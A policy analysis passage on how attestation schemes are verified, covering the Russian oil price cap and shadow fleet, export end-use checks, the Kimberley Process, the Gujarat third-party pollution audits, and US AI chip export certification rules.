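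Estimates of the fleet's size depend on what the researchers count. KSE identified 143 tankers in April 2023, 105 of them at least 15 years old. S&P Global's count of 443 included tankers that had made their first port call or ship-to-ship transfer with Russia since the cap began. By March 2024, the International Group estimated that about 800 tankers had left its clubs because of the cap, though they do not necessarily all carry Russian oil at any one time. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) counts 184 shadow tankers among the 285 tankers that Russia used in October 2026, and 93% of the 184 were more than 15 years old.

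The share of oil they carry is more useful for judging attestation. *Russia appears to have found a way to circumvent $60 barrel price* (Hetzner, 2023) reports a Financial Times analysis of shipping and insurance records, which found that almost three-quarters of Russia's seaborne crude travelled without Western insurance in August 2023. CREA put the shadow fleet's share that month at about half. Part of the gap may come from ships with a Western owner but no Western insurer, which CREA treats as subject to the cap. *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Raghunandan and Katinas, 2025) gives CREA's figures for that month on the same basis as the later ones.

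| Month | Cargo | Subject to the cap | Shadow fleet | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Crude | About half | About half | CREA, in Global Trade Review |
| November 2025 | Crude | 27% | 72% | Raghunandan and Katinas |
| August 2026 | Crude | 34% | 66% | Wickenden and Levi |
| October 2026 | Crude and products | 37% | 63% | Wickenden |
| October 2026 | Crude and products | 33% | 67% | KSE Institute |

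Western-linked tankers carried a larger share of Russian crude in August 2026 than in November 2025, even though the EU and Britain had lowered their price caps in between. If sellers had been obeying the caps, a wider gap between the capped and market prices should have driven them away from Western ships. Sanctions on individual shadow tankers may have pushed some cargoes back to Western ones, but that would not explain how those cargoes met the caps.

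Shadow tankers often change flags. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea, and 20 of them had switched from Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Twelve have already left that flag, mainly for Russia's. Other ships fly false flags, claiming a registration they do not have. Wickenden counts 40 such vessels at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of shadow tankers delivering oil under Russia's own flag rose from 20 to 62, and these tankers now carry 47% of the shadow fleet's oil.

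Insurance is another weakness, because a shadow tanker's cover may exist only on paper, according to The Maritime Executive's *International Group*. KSE Institute found that 78 of the shadow tankers had Russian insurance in October 2026. The destination of 47% of the fleet's shipments was unknown.

Ships inside the scheme sometimes switch off their location signals too, so they can take on cargo at sea without leaving a public record of where it came from. S&P counted 524 ship-to-ship transfers in the first quarter of 2023 in which a vessel did this, up from 161 a year earlier. Just under half of the tankers involved had P&I club cover, so their owners may have needed attestations for any Russian oil they received this way.

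### Insurers who could not check the price

The International Group told parliament that the trader's attestation was "merely a self-declaration" and that its clubs and their shipowners were "not in a position to assess the validity of the information provided". The clubs also doubted that they could check itemised freight costs, and they were unsure what practical steps an insurer had to take before relying on an attestation.

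The clubs had commercial reasons to criticise the cap, because they had lost the business of hundreds of ships as a result of it. But the official guidance itself assumes that insurers normally have no access to the price. The clubs said they would cancel a shipowner's cover over a breach, but they objected to having to enforce the cap without statutory powers. They also warned that heavier duties would send more trade to the shadow fleet.

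CREA wants insurers to check bank statements, according to Gândul's *Veniturile Rusiei din petrol și gaze au atins cel mai mare nivel* (2026). A statement supplied directly by the bank would be outside the trader's control, so it would expose a trader who received $75 and attested to $60. The insurer would still miss inflated freight unless it also traced payments to the shipping company and knew who owned it. Babina and her colleagues recommended auditing the attestations, with a focus on the riskiest trades. Kozmino would have been an obvious place to start, because almost every sale there was above the cap.

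### Enforcement against papers and ships

Governments made little use of the attestations at first. Global Witness learned through freedom-of-information requests that OFSI had collected no attestations from oil traders and only five reports from other firms by 15 February 2023, ten weeks into the scheme. British companies had been involved in 12% of the ESPO trades alone. An OFAC spokesperson said the agency "doesn't 'collect' attestations". Swiss officials said that, to their knowledge, firms had no duty to report, and the Greek authorities declined to comment.

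A scheme that leaves the papers with the firms deters fraud only if investigators ask for them. OFSI later sent the P&I clubs detailed requests, including questions about their members' possible future voyages, which the clubs said they could not answer. As of March 2024, nobody had accused an International Group club of wrongdoing.

Other measures targeted ships. In June 2023 the EU told its ports to turn away tankers that had loaded oil at sea or switched off their location signals, if officials suspected a breach of the cap. US enforcement reduced the number of ships willing to carry Russian oil, according to a Reuters report on gCaptain, *Western insurers say Russian oil price cap pushing more ships*. In January 2025 the US Treasury announced a major new enforcement initiative and, as Kilian et al. note, acknowledged that its earlier efforts had been insufficient.

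Governments have also sanctioned many tankers. This avoids the main difficulty with attestations, because officials can sanction a ship without proving what anyone paid for its cargo. In November 2026 Britain added more shadow tankers to its sanctions list and became the first country to sanction all ten of Russia's largest oil producers, according to Report's *UK expands Russia sanctions to oil producers and shadow fleet vessels* (2026). Four days later, Schuler (2026) reported in *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* that the EU had extended its sanctions to the businesses supporting the fleet.

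Sanctioned tankers still carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. Of the 41 tankers that had used Equatorial Guinea's flag, 40 were on at least one country's sanctions list. LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026) reported in October that the United States was considering whether to let legitimate operators buy blacklisted tankers and use them free of sanctions.

### Did the cap reduce Russia's income?

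The cap may have lowered the price of Russian oil even where sellers ignored it, so this evasion doesn't prove that it failed. American officials argued in early 2023 that the cap strengthened the bargaining position of buyers in countries such as India, who could threaten to pay no more than $60. A British parliamentary inquiry heard both sides in 2024. According to Lloyd's List's *‘Leaky’ Russia oil price cap being ‘breached left and right’*, the think tank RUSI said the cap was working better than sceptics suggested.

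The cap's effect is hard to separate from that of the EU's ban on importing Russian crude by sea, which began on the same day. Babina and her colleagues thought the import ban was the main cause of the discounts. The discounts had appeared in the spring of 2022, before governments had debated the details of a cap, and were largest at the Baltic and Black Sea ports that had lost European customers. Oil from Pacific ports, which had never depended on European buyers, sold at almost the world price.

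Kilian and his co-authors judged the cap more harshly, concluding that its direct effect on the price was negligible. They used a model of world oil supply and demand to explain the $32 increase in the Urals discount. After they subtracted shipping costs, a modest increase in India's bargaining power could explain the remaining $17. They attribute that power to the import ban, which left Russia with few large buyers. Enforcement could not have mattered while Urals sold below $60, and the cap did not hold prices down when they rose later in 2023.

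They do credit the cap with persuading the EU to drop its planned outright ban on shipping services, a ban that might have caused a global price surge and a recession. A comment piece in Lloyd's List made much the same point, though it otherwise dismissed the cap as a flawed regime.

The European Commission's estimate is far more favourable to the cap. In a report to EU governments on 24 November 2026, it estimated that Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude without it, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026). It estimated that Russia had lost another $10–15 billion on refined products since March. Russia's crude revenue for January to September 2026 was $102 billion, already more than in all of 2025, because war in the Middle East had raised prices.

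The Commission was assessing its own policy, and its figure for crude looks high if it covers only those nine months. In August, Urals sold for $22 a barrel less than Brent. Russia ships about 3.5 million barrels of crude a day by sea, so that discount would be worth roughly $21 billion over nine months. By the Commission's figure, the cap would have cost Russia more than the entire discount, even though longer voyages and the loss of European buyers also contributed to it. The estimate would be more plausible if it covered a longer period or if discounts were larger earlier in the year.

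Both sides agree that the shadow fleet cost Russia money. The Commission thinks the total probably exceeds $10 billion, about a tenth of Russia's crude revenue in 2025. Over the four years of the cap, that averages 2% to 3% of 2025 crude revenue per year. But buying tankers is largely a one-off cost, and the ships have weakened the cap ever since. Hilgenstock told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was regrettable the coalition had not enforced the cap properly "when we had more leverage".

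CREA has published estimates for a stricter cap of $30 a barrel. Katinas and Raghunandan (2025) calculated that it would have cut Russia's oil export revenue by 40% between December 2022 and October 2025. For October 2026, Wickenden estimates a 25% cut in seaborne oil revenue, or €3.4 billion, assuming full enforcement and lower caps on refined products too. With Urals at around $70 or more, a $30 limit on every barrel would have removed over half of the revenue from crude, so the 25% figure seems to assume that most of the oil would still be sold outside the cap.

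## Who checks the attester: end-use certificates, diamonds and pollution audits

A firm that cares only about money will sign a false attestation if the profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection:

profit > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a distributor can make an extra $2 million by selling restricted servers to a forbidden buyer and attesting that they went to a permitted one. Investigators catch one such lie in 20, and the fine is $10 million. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the distributor can still expect to gain $1.5 million by lying. To remove the gain, the government must either catch one lie in five or raise the fine to $40 million.

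Raising the fine is cheaper than hiring investigators, but a court can't collect more than the firm has. If the owners of a shell company have moved the profit elsewhere and left $300,000 in its account, they risk only $300,000, and the lie pays even if investigators catch it every time. Prison sentences and lost business also deter lying, but only among people a court can reach and firms that intend to keep trading. A Dubai trader who signed a false oil attestation had little to fear from either.

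### What a safe harbour does to the sums

The distributor's attestation also goes to firms that had no part in the lie, such as the carrier that flies the servers out. Suppose the carrier earns $20,000 per shipment, one shipment in ten has a false attestation, and the chance of detection and the fine are the same as before. Under strict liability, the carrier's expected penalty per shipment is 1/10 × 1/20 × $10 million, or $50,000, which is more than it earns. It could pay $10,000 per shipment for an investigation that exposes any false attestation. It would then turn away one shipment in ten, so its average fee would fall to $18,000, leaving $8,000 after the investigation.

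Under a safe harbour, the carrier is penalised only if officials can prove it had reason to know of the lie. If they can prove this in only one case in ten, its expected penalty falls to $5,000.

| Average result per shipment | Carrier does not investigate | Carrier investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Loses $30,000 | Gains $8,000 |
| Safe harbour | Gains $15,000 | Gains $8,000 |

With the safe harbour, the carrier earns more by not investigating. This also helps the distributor, whose lie the carrier would otherwise have discovered before the servers left. Every firm that handles the shipment afterwards has the same incentive, so a long chain of attestations may contain no investigation.

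A government can restore the incentive to investigate by protecting only the carriers that do so. But if an investigation cost $20,000, the carrier would lose $2,000 per shipment and would stop carrying these goods, including legitimate shipments. The oil coalition faced this trade-off and chose to keep oil shipments going.

### End-use certificates and the inspectors behind them

Governments have long asked for attestations from buyers of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In an end-use certificate, the buyer or final user states what it will do with the goods and promises not to pass them on without permission. The signer is usually a ministry or armed force of the importing country for major weapons, and a company for dual-use goods. The signer wants the goods and is outside the exporting country's jurisdiction, so the exporting country sends inspectors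 to check some deliveries.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security checks dual-use goods. A specialist searches shipping and licence records for suspicious exports and tries to get the invoice and shipping papers from the exporter. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer then visits the customer to look for the goods. The officer recommends a favourable rating if the customer is using them as the licence allows, and an unfavourable one if there are signs of diversion or another violation. If the officer can't complete the check, perhaps because nobody can find the company, the rating is "unverified".

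The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, about one for every 560 licence applications the bureau processed in calendar year 2025. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, when a bad result can support a prosecution but does not bring the goods back.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Most of the exports checked went to other countries, and the concern was that someone would send them on to Russia or Belarus.

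| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |

Officers failed to complete 94 of the 676 checks, more than twice the number that found signs of a violation. Some of these failures may be more worrying than an unfavourable rating, because a front company has good reason to avoid a check. In one case, an officer reported that a company had not responded and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the final recipient was supposedly based. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties that US officials could not confirm as genuine. Nobody nominated the company for the list, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

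The bureau added only eight of the 94 unverified cases to the public list, though its policy did not require it to add them all. The policy did require specialists to put every case on an internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. They added 26 promptly and 23 over a year late, and left out 15. They added 19 names only after the auditors asked about them.

Supervisors also gave final ratings without seeing much of the evidence. Of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping papers or other supporting documents in the bureau's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find any records, not even the officer's report of the visit.

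According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, officers check less than 1% of exported items each year. A suspicious shipment is presumably more likely to be checked, because specialists are supposed to pick the riskiest. But most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main selection criteria. One looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back five years. A 2020 audit had already found that specialists used different methods to select shipments.

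If inspection were the only way to expose a false certificate, a 1% chance of inspection would require a penalty of 100 times the profit to deter lying. US export law normally caps civil fines at twice the value of the transaction, so a seller with a 20% profit margin would find lying worthwhile unless the chance of detection was at least 10%. In fiscal 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security completed 53 administrative cases and imposed $108 million in penalties, of which $95 million fell on one software company, Cadence Design Systems. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000.

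Investigators also use tips and intelligence, and courts can send people to prison, so the deterrent is stronger than these figures suggest. The Super Micro smuggling case tests this deterrent. Prosecutors allege that servers they value at $2.5 billion went through front companies in Southeast Asia. The three accused, one of whom was a co-founder and board member, face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. If the allegations about dummy servers are true, giving notice of inspections is a serious weakness, because a dishonest company has time to arrange what inspectors will see.

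The State Department checks arms exports through a separate programme, Blue Lantern. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. The share fell below a third in 2025, according to the firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. These rates are far higher than the 6% in the Russia and Belarus checks, but they do not show that buyers divert arms more often than dual-use goods, because the two agencies choose and rate their cases separately and neither draws a random sample of exports.

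Adding staff has not solved the problem. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the bureau's funded posts rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and both audits' critical findings on selection date from that period. Congress has since passed a law requiring annual reports on end-use checks that involve companies on two of the bureau's restricted lists, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

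### Diamonds with government certificates

In the Kimberley Process, the attester is a government. Countries set up the scheme in 2003, with help from the diamond industry and campaign groups, to stop rebel armies from financing wars with rough diamonds. An exporter takes a parcel of stones to a government office, where officials seal it in a tamper-resistant container and issue a certificate that the stones are not conflict diamonds. Officials in the importing country check the certificate and the seal. Members may trade rough diamonds only with other members, so a parcel without a certificate has few legal buyers.

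The certificate covers a parcel, and officials generally can't tell where a stone came from by looking at it, so they depend on the dealers' records. The seal protects the parcel only after certification. If a dealer mixes smuggled stones with local ones before the parcel reaches the export office, the smuggled stones leave with a genuine certificate. Traders later sort stones from several countries by size and quality, and the certificate for a new parcel may give its origin only as mixed.

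Zimbabwe exposed a different fault in the scheme, which defines conflict diamonds as stones that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Under this definition, diamonds that a government's own soldiers mined by force could still qualify for a certificate. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed many of the unlicensed miners there. The scheme halted exports from Marange in 2009 but allowed them to resume in 2011, and Global Witness, which had campaigned for the scheme's creation, left in protest.

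The same definition protects Russia's exports. *Kimberley Process*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says Russia produces about a third of the world's diamonds and accuses it of using the proceeds to fund its invasion of Ukraine. Because Russia's government is recognised, its officials can truthfully certify these stones, and even a perfect inspection system would find no violation.

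Members have tried to change the definition. At their annual meeting in Dubai in November 2025, many Western countries wanted it to cover state armed forces, while many African countries did not, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* reports that the talks failed for the third year in a row. The EU also complained that others had blocked discussion of Russia's diamonds. The delegates could not choose a chair for 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025).

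The Kimberley Process makes decisions by consensus, so a state that profits from a narrow definition of conflict diamonds can help to block a wider one. A treaty on AI training would have the same weakness if governments certified their own data centres and each could veto changes to what the certificate had to cover.

### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

The best evidence on how to make attesters honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and send a report to the state's pollution control board.

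As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications and to get a new certificate from the board every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

Nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements. The board did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never used them, and lost in 2010. A teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016) quotes the High Court's order that the data should not "collect dust in the archives".

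Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They randomly divided the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240. The control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways over two years:

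- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning and typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

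Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants. The auditors did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the board. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported under each system with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

### Fewer false readings, and somewhat less pollution

In the control group, auditors reported 93% of readings for suspended particles in chimney smoke as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor who had skipped the measurement could write down a number in this range without attracting attention.

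The researchers looked for the same pattern across eight air and water pollutants:

| Control plants, all pollutants | Readings within the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Colleges' measurements | 56% |
| Auditors' reports | 85% |

The 29-percentage-point difference is the rate of false compliance. It was 23 points lower in the treatment group, a fall of about 80%. Some false reporting remained, and auditors there still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

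Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked in both groups, and the same firms were less likely to report compliance at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. The auditors did not necessarily make more profit, either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than the usual one, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

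About six months after the last audits, a survey of all the plants found that pollution was also lower in the treatment group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average and by 0.30 for water pollution. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit for plants whose waste water gets no further treatment.

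This result is less secure than the one on false reports. The fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant, and the fall in water pollution was significant only at the 10% level. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

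The plants' response fits the incentive model. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant emitted more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the dirtiest plants, and these were the ones that cleaned up.

About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in the first year, despite the threat of closure, and the treatment did not significantly change that share. The effect on pollution was smaller among plants that did file, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty control plants avoided the audit.

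### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately, but two results hint at individual effects. The pollution that treatment auditors reported fell throughout the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, exactly when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at control plants also became more accurate after the colleges re-measured one of their plants, probably because they realised it could happen again.

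Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants could choose the firm that gave the most favourable results. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the laboratory work. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment does not prove it.

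They also estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive. Two years may be too short to show how people would adapt. For instance, the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors, and someone would then have to check the colleges.

Gujarat adopted much of the system. In 2012 the board's leadership approved random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software has assigned auditors across the state since 2015, so that neither plants nor officials can choose them. It also says that the original experiment cut air and water pollution by 28%. J-PAL is the researchers' own network, and its figure sounds more certain than the published results, which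 showed no clear fall in air pollution.

India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, and auditors who break the rules can be suspended or banned, according to a summary by TaxTMI, a tax and law website. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need repeat audits by regulators and a central fund for auditors' fees, so that plants do not pay their auditors directly.

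### Four choices in designing an attestation scheme

These schemes differ in who chooses the attester, who pays it, whether anyone measures again, and who suffers if the statement is false. Like Gujarat's old auditors, a cloud provider vouching for a customer is chosen and paid by the party it vouches for.

| Scheme | Who chooses the attester | Who pays the attester | Who checks again | Who is liable |
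|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price cap | The trader attests to its own sale | It profits from the sale | Investigators, rarely | The trader; others if they had reason to know |
| End-use certificate | The buyer attests to its own plans | It gets the goods | US officers, for under 1% of items | The exporter, and the buyer if a court can reach it |
| Kimberley Process | The exporting state | It earns revenue from the diamonds | Importing officials check the papers and seal | The state, if the other members agree |
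| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The auditor, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Colleges, for 20% of readings | The auditor, through lower pay in the second year |
| Cloud provider | The customer | The customer | Nobody, unless a rule requires it | Depends on the rule |

A government could assign an auditor to each cloud provider at random. It could not sensibly assign customers that way, because they choose providers for their chips, prices and locations. Learning how a large data centre works takes time, so a new auditor every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client, as in financial accounting. There may also be too few qualified firms for random assignment to make much difference, especially if most of them already sell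 other services to the big cloud companies.

An audit fee has to cover the cost of the work, whoever pays it. The low prices that auditors charged in Gujarat were a public sign that many of their readings were made up, and a regulator could have noticed them without visiting a plant. If a firm offered to audit tens of thousands of AI chips for less than the cost of inspecting them, its report would deserve the same suspicion.

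Frequent re-checks allow much smaller penalties. If inspectors re-check 20% of statements and always spot a lie, a penalty of five times the profit from lying removes the expected gain. If they re-check only 1%, the penalty must be 100 times the profit. The colleges in Gujarat could measure pollution ten days later because the factories were still running, but a training run may have finished by the time an inspector arrives. A second measurement would therefore need an independent meter during the run or records that the provider could not alter afterwards.

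Reputation could make some of this unnecessary. Cloud computing has a few large attesters, each with more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration gives auditors a better reason to be honest, but point out that it has not kept reporting reliable in the United States without oversight. For example, three agencies dominated credit rating before the financial crisis, and issuers paid them to rate their securities.

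## What US export rules make chip sellers and data centres certify

Since January 2024 the United States has tried four times to make cloud firms, data centres or chip sellers vouch for who uses advanced AI chips. The first attempt never took effect, and the government repealed the second. The other two, both from 2026, are in force. The January rule covers chips going to China, and the November rule covers chips outside China whose computing power Chinese companies rent.

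### Two attempts that failed

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and certify every year that they had a programme for this. The proposal would also have required them to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department never finalised the proposal. No later US rule has come as close to requiring cloud providers to vouch for training runs.

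The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with shipments of chips. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also put a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

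Data-centre operators could seek advance approval under this rule instead of a licence for each shipment. A company from the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in many countries. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which covered a single country. In return, operators had to meet security standards and report to the bureau.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month the bureau announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier rule, including its approval programme for data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

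### What a seller certifies to ship chips to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

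TPP is the measure of computing power in US export rules. National Law Review (2026) gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

The rate is in trillions of operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. A limit set in TPP avoids the dispute over number formats that complicates a limit set in FLOP.

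The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the limit, and Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is far above it.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to supply nine things:

| | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip's specifications and the number sold to US customers | The exporter |
| 2 | Exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers | The exporter and its chip manufacturer |
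| 3 | China and Macau will get no more than half the computing power that US customers have bought in the same chip | The exporter |
| 4 | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no access for listed parties, even remotely | The buyer |
| 5 | A description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures | The buyer |
| 6 | A list of intended remote users linked to eight named places | The buyer |
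| 7 | Promises about model weights and algorithms, if the buyer rents out computing | The buyer and its customers |
| 8 | A description of the buyer's physical security | The buyer |
| 9 | An independent laboratory will review every shipment | The laboratory |

The first three concern the exporter's own business, and officials can compare them with sales and customs records. For example, if American customers have bought 400,000 units of a chip since its launch, Chinese buyers can receive at most 200,000. An exporter that misstated these numbers would be lying about facts it knows and has recorded in its accounts.

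For the next five, the exporter depends largely on the buyer. It has to obtain a description of the buyer's customer checks and pass this to the bureau, but it does not have to test whether the buyer carries them out, so a Chinese cloud company could have an excellent written procedure and ignore it.

The list covers remote users with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter gets the names from the buyer or from another party that knows them. The list contains the users the buyer intends to serve, so even if the buyer is honest, it can be out of date once the chips are running. It would also omit a front company based elsewhere with owners who appear to be local.

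### Promises about model weights

A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. It must also promise not to give military users or other prohibited parties remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

These promises cover what happens after training ends. The chip seller has no evidence of this, and the buyer may have little. If the buyer rents the chips to an AI company, that company controls the model's weights and can download them to its own computers, then copy them or run them for anyone. Read literally, the first promise would also forbid the buyer from publishing the weights of a model trained on the chips, because it could not name in advance everyone who would download them. Several leading Chinese developers publish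 their models this way.

Under the rule, the exporter "verifies" these points, "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". But if the exporter only asks the buyer, it adds its signature to the buyer's attestation without checking it.

### The laboratory tests the chip

The rule's strictest requirement is testing by an independent laboratory. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there before they leave. It cannot be under Chinese control, own a stake in anyone involved in the sale, or profit from the export except through its fee. It confirms that each chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory capacity, memory bandwidth and connection speed are no higher than the application states. It can test a sample from each shipment, as long as it chooses the sample itself.

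The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it. The same arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat, though the bureau argues that the tests will be unbiased because the laboratories are independent of manufacturers. Bias is less of a worry here because anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test on a chip from the same batch, and because the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters who use a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

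No independent party checks how anyone uses the chips. The laboratory's work ends before export, and the rule does not require an auditor to visit the data centre and compare its customers with the list. The bureau says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. In practice, its officers can inspect a data centre in China only if the Chinese government lets them in.

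The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is little time to identify a foreign cloud company's customers.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of that overseas capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report.

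On 19 November 2026 the bureau published an interim final rule to restrict this trade. Such a rule takes effect at once, while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until January 2027. The new rule's main provision, § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

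National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The amount of training this allows follows from the formula for counting operations. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, the chips would deliver 3 × 10^17 per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

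3 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

A restricted company at the threshold would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations using 16-bit numbers, or about half as long using 8-bit numbers. It could still do useful work, such as adapting an existing model or serving one to customers.

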